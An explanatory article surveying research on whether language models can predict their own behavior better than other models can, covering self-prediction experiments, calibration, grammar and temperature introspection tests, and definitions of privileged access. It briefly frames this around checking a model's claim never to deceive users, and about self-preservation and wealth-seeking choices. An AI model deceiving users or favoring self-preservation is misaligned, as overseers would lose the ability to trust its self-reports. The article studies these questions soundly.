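# Privileged self-knowledge in language models' predictions of their own behavior

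## What it means for a model to know its own behavior better than others do

Privileged self-knowledge is knowledge that a model has about itself and that an outsider could not get from the same evidence. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether it would ever mislead someone to get a job done, and it replies, "I would not deceive a user to finish a task." If the model has privileged self-knowledge, this reply can tell the user something they had no other way of learning. Experiments since 2024 have given conflicting results on whether models have such knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that it is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

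When a model is asked how it would behave, it can predict its conduct without drawing on any fact about itself. Its training text contains plenty about how AI assistants behave and how they ought to behave, and a model that had absorbed only this would say that it does not deceive, whatever it did in practice. Even if that were true, an analyst who had read the same text could have made the same prediction, so asking the model would have added nothing. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, object that earlier comparisons of what models say with what they do lacked an outside prediction of this kind to compare with the model's own. Alternatively, the model's answer may depend partly on something in its workings that the analyst cannot access. The answer would then be evidence in its own right, and it would matter most where checking is hard, as with long tasks that involve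 many tools and are expensive to stage.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Object-level behavior is what a model does when given a prompt (the text it has to respond to), as opposed to what it says it would do. Self-prediction is a model's forecast of its own object-level behavior, made without first producing that behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual test in this field in *Looking Inward*. Asking a model "What would you answer to the following prompt?" is too easy, because the model can ignore the hypothetical and simply answer the prompt. They instead asked for a property of the response, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favor the more wealth-seeking option. They also did not let the models write out any reasoning first, which prevented them from writing a full response and then describing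 it. In a separate session, they ran the same model on the prompt alone and compared its response with the prediction.

In cross-prediction, one model predicts another model's behavior, usually after being finetuned on records of that behavior. Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the trainer wants. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that kind of output more likely, including on similar inputs outside the examples.

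Privileged access is a way of knowing facts about oneself that is unavailable to an observer with the same external evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger. A person knows she is hungry without watching her own behavior, while everyone else has to rely on her face, her words or measurements of her body. Philosophers have traditionally treated this asymmetry as a mark of introspection, but *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) notes that several accounts of human introspection give it less weight. The paper's own "lightweight" definition of introspection for language models requires only that a model accurately report an internal state and that the state help cause the report.

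Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows her the thermometer when she wakes, and asks whether she has a fever. She answers correctly, and her temperature caused the reading she relied on, but anyone else in the room could have read it too. They prefer a definition that counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

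So being right about itself isn't enough to show that a model knows itself better than others do. Binder and colleagues give two plainer examples. A model that correctly reports 6 as the second digit of 9 × 4 shows no special knowledge of itself, since many models would report the same. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly says that it is GPT-4o, the statement very probably comes from its training data or its prompt.

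### The test with two models

The test starts with a model, M1, and a record of what M1 does on a large number of prompts. Researchers turn the record into questions and answers ("Suppose you were asked the following. Would your answer be an even number?") and finetune M1 on them. They finetune a different model, M2, on the same questions with the same answers, so that M2 also learns to forecast M1. Then both models answer questions about M1's behavior on tasks that appeared in neither one's training, and the researchers compare the scores. The self-advantage is the amount by which M1 comes out ahead:

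self-advantage = (accuracy of M1 at predicting M1) − (accuracy of the best fair outside predictor of M1)

In an experiment with only one M2, that model stands in for the best outside predictor.

Both models have learned from the same examples, so if M1 consistently predicts its own behavior better than M2 does, it is probably using something more. Its own internal states are the obvious candidate. Binder and colleagues found such a lead for most of the models they tried. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the same reasoning from a model's outputs to its internal processes. If a model has privileged access, then after training on explanations of its own computations, it should explain them better than another model trained on the same explanations.

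This test depends on a fair comparison between M1 and M2. M2 might be the weaker model, so Binder and colleagues also ran the test with the roles swapped. If each model predicts itself better than the other can, a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. M2 might have needed more examples, which researchers can check by adding some and seeing whether its accuracy still improves. Finetuning M1 also changes the behavior it is supposed to predict. Binder and colleagues trained M2 on M1's behavior after that finetuning, which if anything favors M2. Li and colleagues instead have a finetuned copy explain the original model, which stays fixed, and they concede that the copy is then not strictly explaining itself.

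Even when M1 predicts its own behavior better than M2 does in a fair test, it can be unclear what that lead means. M1 resembles itself more closely than any M2 does, and this alone might produce the lead. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also argues that a model can have access to its internal states without monitoring them. Finally, the lead is only over the M2s that researchers have tried. A better M2 could shrink it, and no experiment can rule out that one exists.

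The only thing M2 may not do is run M1 on the test prompt and look at the result. Anyone with access to M1 could do this, so Binder and colleagues and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, both grant that the forecasts have no practical use in themselves. Researchers use them to measure whether self-reports carry extra information in cases where the answer can be checked, hoping to learn something about the cases where it can't.

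### An invented example with 100 prompts

Suppose M1 handles 100 office situations in which something has gone wrong with an order. In each, it takes one of four actions: it tells the customer, tells the manager, repairs the mistake quietly, or leaves it alone. It tells the customer in 40 of the 100. A forecaster who knows only that this is M1's most common action can guess it every time and be right 40 times. This score is the most-common-answer baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent answer to a type of question. Binder and colleagues count a self-prediction that does no better than this as a failure.

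After training on M1's record, M2 gets 45 right and M1 gets 60, so the self-advantage is 15 points. M1 beats the baseline by 20 points, but 5 of those are not evidence of privileged access, because M2 gained the same 5 by training on the record. The 15-point estimate is also uncertain because there are so few prompts. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 point to about 29.

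Suppose that in another 100 situations the sensible action still varies from case to case but is fairly obvious each time, and nearly every assistant picks the same one. M1 predicts its own action correctly 90 times. M2 also predicts M1's action correctly 90 times, and it hardly needs the record, since it can work out what it would do itself and predict that M1 will do the same.

| | Models behave differently | Models behave alike |
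|---|---|---|
| Most-common-answer baseline | 40 | 40 |
| M2 predicting M1 | 45 | 90 |
| M1 predicting M1 | 60 | 90 |
| Self-advantage | 15 | 0 |

M1's forecasts are far more accurate in the right-hand column, but they give no sign of privileged access there. A manager who only wanted to know what M1 would do would be better off with M2's forecasts in the second set of situations than with M1's own in the first, where M1 is wrong about itself 40 times in 100. Accuracy and self-advantage are different measures, and a high value of one implies little about the other.

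The zero is also weak evidence that M1 *lacks* access. M1 might be consulting its own internal states in all 90 cases, and the test could not detect it because M2 reaches the same answers in another way. Experimenters therefore look for behavior on which models differ. Binder and colleagues chose pairs of models that behave differently on the test tasks but have otherwise similar capabilities. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked models for judgments about grammar and analyzed only the items on which at least 5% of their models disagreed, reasoning that easy items leave little room to observe introspection. Blandfort and Pawar estimate, for each of their tests, how much of the measurable variation is specific to the particular model. The share is about 4% for the question of which exam subjects a model finds hard, so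 failing to find self-knowledge there is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Three kinds of prediction

Experiments on self-prediction differ in what they ask the model to forecast, and their results divide along the same lines.

Some questions ask about a property of one response. Examples are the questions about the second character and the even number, and whether a model's reply to a given message would contain a false statement. The prompt is fixed, the model responds to it once, and the forecast is right or wrong. M1 could have an advantage on these questions. Binder and colleagues suggest that it might compute its likely response internally and then read off the property, a mechanism they call self-simulation. M2 can run the same procedure, but it will get its own response instead of M1's.

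Other experiments test whether a model can predict if a change to the prompt would change its answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case with Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google. A user asked it to explain a script containing a small function that returns random numbers, and in 26 of 30 attempts it gave the wrong range for the function's output. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range that the arithmetic does not produce. When the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The model must then say whether its description would have been different with the new names, and the correct answer is yes. Li and colleagues use a simpler version called the hint setting, in which the prompt contains a suggested answer and the model must say whether its own answer would change without the suggestion. These questions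 come close to asking a model *why* it answered as it did. They are harder than questions about a single response because the model must compare its response with one it never gave. They also need a rule for what counts as a change, since the same prompt can yield different responses on different attempts. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it changes the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changes it by 15 or less, and they exclude edits in between.

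The remaining experiments measure how well a model can estimate how often it behaves in a certain way across many situations. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a model answers exam questions in several subjects, and the experimenters push back on its correct answers and record how often it gives in. The model then estimates that rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates. It is close to 1 if the model gives higher estimates for the subjects where it gives in more often, and close to 0 if its estimates are unrelated to its behavior. The outside predictor can be the average measured behavior of other models, or the same model's answer to a question about "capable AI agents in general", instead of a finetuned M2. Self-simulation helps less with these estimates. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because a single run of the model produces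 one response, not a rate over hundreds of situations.

The statement "I would not deceive a user to finish a task" is a claim that the model's rate of deception across such tasks is zero or near it. Checking it requires counting how often the model deceives users across a large collection of tasks in which deception would help. If a model predicts the second character of its next reply better than an M2 with the same training examples can, that is evidence of privileged access to a property of one response. Testing whether any such access extends to how often the model deceives people requires experiments on rates.

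## The first positive result: models trained to predict single responses

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues reported that language models, after training, predicted properties of their own responses better than other models with the same training predicted them. A revised version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. All the questions were about single responses to fixed prompts.

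Binder and colleagues counted M1 as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if M1 reported the fact correctly when asked and a stronger model, given M1's training data and the same question, failed to. This definition rules out some sources of M1's knowledge but doesn't specify how M1 arrives at the fact. In the preprint, they asked whether models have knowledge that is neither contained in their training data nor "inferable" from it. In the conference version, they changed this to "easily inferred", which is easier to defend because a model's weights result from its training data and some random choices made during training. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore, in principle, rebuild the model and read off any fact about it.

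The experiments also fell short of the definition because M2 never received all of M1's training data. It received examples of M1's behavior instead, which the researchers assumed were about as useful for predicting M1. If M1's original training data contained something relevant that the examples left out, M1 could, without any introspection, have predicted its own behavior better than M2 did.

### How the researchers trained and tested the models

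Binder and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta short prompts that different models tend to answer differently. In the six sets of prompts used for training, a model had to complete a sentence from Wikipedia, continue a sequence of countries or colors, answer a school science question, or choose between two options in a situation involving wealth or power. Another six sets, kept for testing, used sentences from stories, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, exam questions from many subjects, and choices involving short-term gain or self-preservation.

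A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. The researchers used this setting for the main test so that each prompt had one response to predict.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and the model responds "Togo". The researchers extracted a property of this response, such as its second character, "o". In a training example, they then asked what the second character of the model's response to that prompt would be and gave "o" as the correct answer. "Togo" did not appear in the example. They trained each model on about 30,000 such examples.

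The properties included the first, second or third character or word of a response, whether it began with a vowel, and whether a number was even. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to say whether it would choose one of two named options, and for the situations involving wealth, power and the like, whether it would pick, for instance, the more wealth-seeking option. Testing used the same properties as training but new kinds of prompts. A model that had practiced predicting the second character of Wikipedia completions now had to predict the second character of the next animal in a sequence. Success therefore shows that the model had done more than memorize answers to particular prompts, but not that it could predict a property it had never practiced on.

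The models had to answer at once, without the written reasoning usually called "chain of thought".

### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

Before training, the models did about as well as the most-common-answer baseline. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, Llama 70B 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%. After training, their accuracy on the held-out sets was 49.4%, 48.5% and 37.3%. Part of this gain came from the models learning to answer in the required form. The untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, and the researchers counted every refusal as a wrong prediction.

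The average also combines very different results for different properties. Trained GPT-4o was right 92.3% of the time about whether its choice would be among two named options, 63.2% of the time about the first word of its response, and 8.8% of the time about the third word, which was no better than the baseline.

The evidence for privileged access comes from the comparison with M2. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5%. Llama, trained on GPT-4o's record, predicted GPT-4o's behavior with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4%. Llama's self-advantage was therefore about 17 points and GPT-4o's about 13. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points, and none on the kinds of prompts used in training. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was generally too weak to do the reasoning that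 self-prediction requires.

They considered several other ways in which M1 could have come out ahead:

- M2 might have needed more examples. The researchers varied the number that GPT-4o received about Llama from 1,000 to 30,000. Its accuracy rose to 35.2% at 10,000 and then stopped rising. At 30,000 it was 35.1%, a little higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, which would put Llama's lead nearer 13 points than 17.
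- The wording might have confused M2. All the questions addressed the model as "you", even when the right answers came from another model. For the conference version, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 with "another model" in place of "you". Its accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.
- M1 might behave according to a simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a sequence. M2 could then have learned the rule from the examples, and there would have been no lead to explain.
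- M1 might have memorized facts about its own behavior before the experiment began. The researchers reply that the untrained models predicted themselves poorly. Since those models refused so many of the questions, their low scores are weak evidence about what they knew.

The first two checks are the most informative because they address disadvantages that M2 had or might have had. Neither brought M2 close to M1. The measured lead for the three stronger models therefore looks reliable, at least against the outside models the researchers tried.

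### Predicting probabilities as well as answers

Binder and colleagues also tested whether models were calibrated, meaning that their predictions reflected how likely their different responses were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. "Cat" and "bat" both have "a" as their second character, so if the model is perfectly calibrated and must predict the second character of its response, it will say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%.

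This test is hard because all the training examples came from responses at temperature 0, so they contained only the most probable answer. A model trained on the animal prompt would have learned that "a" was correct, but not that "e" would have been correct three times in ten. If it still predicts close to 70% for "a" and 30% for "e", it has probably drawn on something outside those examples.

The researchers used 1,000 prompts and sampled 20 responses and 20 predictions for each, this time at temperature 1, where the model selects tokens in proportion to their probabilities. They sorted the behaviors into bins by how often they occurred and compared, within each bin, the average actual frequency with the average predicted frequency:

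calibration error = average over all bins of |actual frequency − predicted frequency|

If the behaviors in one bin occurred 70% of the time on average and the model predicted them 60% of the time, that bin would contribute an error of 10 points. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

| Property | GPT-4o, by itself | GPT-4o, by outside model | Llama 70B, by itself | Llama 70B, by outside model |
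|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Choice among named options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| Ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 19.5 |

Self-prediction gave the smaller error in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama on the questions about ethical stance, where the outside model was better calibrated than Llama. For Llama's second characters, training Llama reduced the error from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training an outside model on the same record barely reduced it.

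Binder and colleagues report that the models were also well calibrated for their second and third most likely behaviors, with errors between 3.4 and 4.5 points. It may be a mistake to read much into the size of those errors, for arithmetic reasons.

The second most likely behavior cannot have a probability above 50%, nor the third above 33%, and both are usually much lower, which leaves little room for a large error. Large errors are possible for the most likely behavior, where GPT-4o was off by 22.1 points and Llama by 12.3.

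### Changing the model's behavior

If M1 uses information about its own workings when it predicts itself, its predictions should change when its behavior does. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had already trained to predict itself and finetuned it again on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data contained only ordinary prompts and responses, with no hypothetical questions. The researchers then selected held-out prompts on which GPT-4o's response had changed and asked it to predict properties of that response.

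The changed model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. It had received thousands of examples describing the old behavior and none describing the new, so a model that only remembered those examples should have predicted the old behavior more often. GPT-4 showed a larger difference, with 33.6% for the new behavior and 12.2% for the old.

Llama's results were weaker. On average, its predictions matched the new behavior 30.4% of the time and the old behavior 19.5%, but on multiple-choice questions about named options they matched the old behavior 69.6% of the time and the new behavior only 30.4%. The figures printed for GPT-3.5 are probably a mistake. They are identical to that model's scores before and after its first round of training wherever the two charts overlap. For the questions about named options, they also add up to more than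 100%, which is impossible because a yes-or-no prediction about a changed answer can match the old answer or the new one, but not both.

Training can also make a model's responses less varied, which makes them easier to predict by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore repeated the GPT-4o analysis on prompts selected so that this strategy would work equally well for the old and new behavior. The results were almost unchanged, at 36.3% for the new behavior and 21.3% for the old.

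Binder and colleagues call this indirect evidence, and the test had no outside predictor. They argue that a different model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way on unseen prompts, so it could not predict the changes from its own behavior. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The experiment does count against the idea that M1 had merely memorized a description of its habits during training. The ability was fragile, and the models lost it after finetuning on more than 1,000 of Claude's responses.

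### Choices about wealth, power and short-term gain

The questions about "ethical stance" come closest to moral conduct. One prompt proposes a large price increase and offers two replies, "Let's do it!" and "That's unfair to our customers." The model must answer A or B without justification. In a separate session, it must say whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models were trained on choices about wealth and power and tested on choices about short-term gain and self-preservation, such as whether to raise this quarter's profits by cutting corners on quality.

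After training, GPT-4o predicted its choices with 86.8% accuracy, up from 78.0%. Llama rose from 60.4% to 72.7% and GPT-3.5 from 38.7% to 62.1%. These figures are much higher than the overall averages, but there are only two possible answers. A model may strongly favor one of them, in which case the baseline of always guessing the most common answer would also be high.

The calibration results are more useful because they include an outside model. GPT-4o's error in predicting itself was 6.9 points, against 42.4 for the outside model, the largest gap in the table. Llama, however, predicted itself less accurately than the outside model did, with an error of 25.3 points against 19.5. Llama's error had been slightly lower before training, at 24.8 points.

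In the changed-behavior test, Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly predicted its new choices 76.0% of the time, GPT-4 92.4% and Llama 61.3%. The test included only prompts on which the choice had changed, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 69.4% when the researchers equalized the baselines, so it had succeeded partly because its new choices were more uniform.

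There is fair evidence of a self-advantage on these questions for GPT-4o, but little for Llama. The models were also predicting something far removed from conduct. A model that answers "B" to a question about prices has expressed an opinion in one letter, without setting a price or affecting any customer. Predicting that letter and the label it carries is no harder in form than predicting an answer to a science question.

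In the preprint's abstract, Binder and colleagues speculated that we might learn about a model's moral status from its self-reports. In the conference version, that discussion appears only in the appendix. The conference version also omits the preprint's finding that models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion.

### Self-simulation, step by step

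Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 predicts itself by self-simulation. The models they tested process a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one below. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities for the next token. The researchers illustrate their idea with the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and a question about the second character of the model's completion:

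1. The earlier layers process the quoted sentence much as they would if it were the whole prompt, and arrive internally at the likely completion, "Fuji".
2. Later layers apply the question to that result and find its second character, "u".
3. The model outputs "u". The word "Fuji" has affected the answer but never appears in the text.

If M2 would have written "Everest", it will answer "v" instead, and training on M1's record can only partly correct for this. The account also fits the calibration results, because a forward pass gives probabilities for many next tokens, and a model could in principle add up the probabilities of "cat" and "bat" before answering "a".

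It would also explain which properties were hard for the models to predict. In Binder and colleagues' results, trained GPT-4o predicted the first word of its response with 61.6% accuracy, the second with 15.1% and the third with 8.6%. (These figures come from a separate breakdown, so they differ slightly from those above.) A single forward pass is enough to compute how a response begins, but the second word normally depends on the first already being in the text, and a model predicting its own response hasn't written the first word yet. This evidence is suggestive at best, since later words also vary more and would be harder for any predictor.

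A chart in the appendix gives more direct support. It compares the predictions of every model in the study, trained and untrained, with the behavior of every other. After training on about 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior, GPT-4o gave answers that matched Llama's behavior 32% of the time and GPT-4o's own behavior 42% of the time. Llama trained on GPT-4o's behavior matched GPT-4o 37% of the time and itself 45%. All nine models trained to predict another model show this pattern. The training seems to have mostly taught each model to work out its own response and report a property of it, whichever model the examples came from.

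The same chart suggests that similarity between models matters a great deal. A copy of Llama trained to predict GPT-3.5 matched the self-trained Llama's behavior 35% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did after being trained on that Llama's behavior. The copy's training examples taught it nothing about Llama, so its advantage may have come from being the same underlying model.

Binder and colleagues' evidence is entirely behavioral, so it doesn't show what happens inside the models. On their conference poster, they call self-simulation a "speculated mechanism". Checking it would require looking at the internal activity of a model with public weights, such as Llama, to see whether something like "Fuji" is present before the answer "u".

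### Is the hypothetical question only a rephrasing?

Some readers objected that the experiment has nothing to do with introspection. On their view, training teaches the model to ignore the words "Suppose you were asked", so the question about the second character of its response becomes "What is the second character of the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji?" M1 answers this the way it answers the original prompt because it is the same model dealing with nearly the same question, so it naturally agrees with itself more than M2 agrees with it. Nobody would conclude that linear regressions introspect, yet two of them fitted to random halves of a dataset will usually agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a different type of model.

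Binder and colleagues first reply that the model cannot just repeat itself, because its response to the original prompt is "Togo" and its response to the hypothetical is "o". It has to do what they call "an extra computation". The objectors can accept this, because a model also takes an extra step when it names the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", and we learn nothing about the model from that step.

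Binder and colleagues answer that the name of a president's mother follows from facts in the training data, so any sufficiently capable model can infer the same name. But M2 can't infer the second character of M1's response from anything it has learned. After training on thousands of examples of M1's behavior, M2 still gave different answers, and more examples did not help.

They also point out that untrained models do badly on the hypothetical questions, which would be surprising if the questions were plain rephrasings. This reply is less convincing, because the objection is that *training* teaches the model to treat the hypothetical as a rephrasing. The objectors would therefore expect poor results before training, and the refusals lowered those results anyway.

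The two sides are describing almost the same process, since dropping the hypothetical, working out the response and taking its second character amounts to self-simulation. The researchers count this as introspection because their definition leaves open how M1 arrives at a fact, while the objectors want the word to mean something more. The dispute does not affect the measured lead or make the predictions uninformative. A person can learn something about her own values by imagining a dilemma and noticing what she would do. Similarly, whether a model would raise prices is a fact about that model, unlike the capital of France.

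The objection does limit the kind of self-knowledge the experiment supports. Someone who dislikes violent films can predict that she will give the next one a bad review without imagining it scene by scene, because she knows something general about herself. A model that relies on self-simulation doesn't need such general knowledge, but without it, the model has no self-knowledge to draw on when a response is too long to simulate. When Binder and colleagues asked models whether a film review they had yet to write would be favorable, most did no better than the most-common-answer baseline.

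## Self-access or similarity between models: the grammar and temperature experiments

M1 may predict its own behavior better than M2 does only because M1 resembles itself more than M2 does. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and colleagues tested this explanation by including outside models that are nearly copies of the model under test, since resemblance could hardly explain a lead over a near copy. Binder and colleagues' main comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because it had GPT-4o and Llama predict each other, and those models come from different companies.

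### Comparing stated preferences with probabilities

Song and colleagues chose grammar because they could measure a model's preference between two sentences without asking it anything. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The researchers took 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A pair might be "The keys to the cabinet are lost" and "The keys to the cabinet is lost". For each pair they calculated the model's direct preference:

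direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A positive number means the model is more likely to produce sentence 1. They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, in eight wordings with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. They measured the model's stated preference as the difference between the log probabilities of those two answers. Where the question showed both sentences, they averaged over the two orders so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out.

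The researchers did this with 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They did not finetune any of the models, so they were testing whatever self-access ordinary training produces.

For every pairing of a model A with a model B, including A with itself, they calculated the correlation between A's stated preferences and B's direct preferences, using only the 294 sentence pairs on which the results varied enough to be informative. If A can use its own probabilities when it answers, its stated preferences should fit those probabilities better than they fit B's, even when B is almost the same model.

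The researchers measured the similarity between two models in two ways. The first was to rank them by shared origin. A model was closest to itself, and next closest to a "seed variant", which has the same design and training but started from different random weights. Then came the same model before or after training to follow instructions, other models in the family, and finally unrelated models. The second measure was the correlation between the two models' direct preferences.

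### No same-model effect

All 21 models did better than chance on the grammar questions by both methods, so the results do not simply reflect an inability to follow the prompts. But stated and direct preferences often differed, and even within a single model the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25.

A model's statements did not correlate significantly better with its own probabilities than with those of a seed variant, an instruction-trained version or another member of its family. The difference was statistically significant only for unrelated models, where the correlation was just 0.03 lower.

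Song and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. The fit between A's statements and B's probabilities rose with the measured similarity of the two models (coefficient 0.10). After accounting for similarity, they found no additional effect of A and B being the same model. The fit was even 0.05 higher than similarity would predict when B was an unrelated model or a member of A's family. They found no same-model effect among the largest models either.

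Reporting on grammar may be harder than reporting a simple expectation, so Song and colleagues also asked the models which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The nonsense and random sequences have no right answer for the models to agree on, so a self-advantage should appear more easily there. Song and colleagues found no self-advantage in any of the four sources. They conclude that a model's answers contain real information about language but no evidence that the model has privileged access to its own probabilities.

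### How far similarity explains the earlier result

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues got a positive result because they finetuned their models and did not control for resemblance between models. The two sets of results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training. An experiment without training can't show whether resemblance explains the advantage in self-prediction that those models had after training.

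The regression is also a weaker test than it looks, because it would show no same-model effect even for a model with perfect self-access. Suppose a model's stated preferences match its direct preferences exactly. Its statements would have a correlation of 1 with its own probabilities. Their correlation with another model's probabilities would equal the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, say 0.8. In a plot of fit against similarity, every pairing would fall on one straight line, including the pairing of the model with itself. Only the slope of the line would set this model apart, since it would be 1 instead of 0.10.

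Comparing a model with its seed variants has a related problem, because the variants' direct preferences were so close to the model's own that even perfect self-access would have produced only a small lead. The more convincing evidence is that the models' statements matched their own probabilities only loosely, and matched those of unrelated models almost as well. This is good evidence that when untrained models answer questions about language, their reports contain very little information specific to themselves.

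Twins with the same taste in food can each predict what the other will order by deciding what they would order themselves. When one twin predicts her own order this way, she consults her own tastes, which a stranger could not do. But her sister can predict that order just as well, so a comparison between the twins would find no self-advantage.

A model that relied on self-simulation would also predict another model well only if the two were alike. The similarity explanation and self-simulation are therefore compatible, and the chart in Binder and colleagues' appendix fits both. If M1 predicted its own behavior better than a seed variant with the same finetuning did, that would be much stronger evidence that M1 had access to something peculiar to itself. If it did no better, M1 might still be drawing on its internal states, but an outsider could get the same information from a very similar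 model.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Song and colleagues' other experiment responds to an example in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, in which a Gemini model wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. A correct answer satisfies that paper's lightweight definition of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report.

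In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence in no specified style about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran every combination three times at each temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1.

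All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for sentences about the fictional creatures than for sentences about elephants.

The second part of the study used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of guessing which it was:

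| Condition | Who judges the temperature |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The model that wrote the sentence, immediately after writing it |
| Within-model prediction | The same model in a new session, given the sentence and a description of the request |
| Across-model prediction | A different model, given the same information |

Accuracy was no better than guessing randomly between "high" and "low", which is right about half the time. Neither self-reflection nor within-model prediction was more accurate than across-model prediction.

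Temperature is hard for a model to detect because it takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities and leaves a trace only in the tokens selected. A model could still have an advantage if it noticed that it had just written words it considered improbable, since another model would be less able to judge that. These four models showed no sign of doing so. But the result is only weak evidence about quantities that the network itself computes, such as its likely answer to a question.

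### The stricter definition

Song and colleagues' definition requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, though it doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. A model that writes a sentence and infers its temperature from the style doesn't meet this definition, because an outsider can prompt the model, read the sentence and make the same inference. A model would meet it if it could read its temperature from some internal configuration that an outsider could find only through an analysis requiring more computation.

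Computational cost here means the amount of calculation required. A system on inefficient hardware might cost more money to run than a simulation of it, but that would not mean the simulation required less calculation. The researchers also accept that the definition may need to exclude very low-level facts. A model with a quick way to find the value of one artificial neuron would satisfy it, though few people would call that introspection.

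The definition is harder to apply to Binder and colleagues' experiment. To learn the second character of M1's response, an outsider could give M1 the prompt and read the response, which takes about as much computation as asking M1 for a prediction. Song and colleagues count prompting the model as something an outsider can do when they reject the temperature reports. If it also counts here, M1's predictions are not introspection, yet Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues as having found evidence of privileged self-access. The test with two models avoids this problem because M2 is not allowed to run M1. The definition's condition on computation makes more sense for long tasks. Staging a task with hundreds of steps takes far more computation than asking for a forecast, so a forecast would meet the definition if it were more accurate than any outside estimate made with the same amount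 of computation.

Aoki and colleagues apply a related requirement when testing whether models can *control* their internal states. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score, without explaining that the score came from its internal activity. In one version, the score measured how positive that activity was. Because the text never changed, an observer reading it could not tell what the score measured. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. In the version that measured positivity, the internal measure rose over the turns even when the scores were random.

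### Lindsey's interpretation

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts much of this criticism but still thinks Binder and colleagues' result reflects a real ability of models to model themselves better than they model other models. He attributes this to a model's privileged access to "its own set of learned abstractions", the concepts it formed in training. He does not think the experiments show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

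Suppose M1 tends to group animals by habitat and M2 tends to group them by size. Given the same sequence of animals to continue, they will often choose different ones. When M1 predicts its own next animal, it relies on the same grouping that will produce its response, and it can do this without knowing that it groups animals by habitat. M2 has to learn M1's grouping from examples, and its own grouping interferes.

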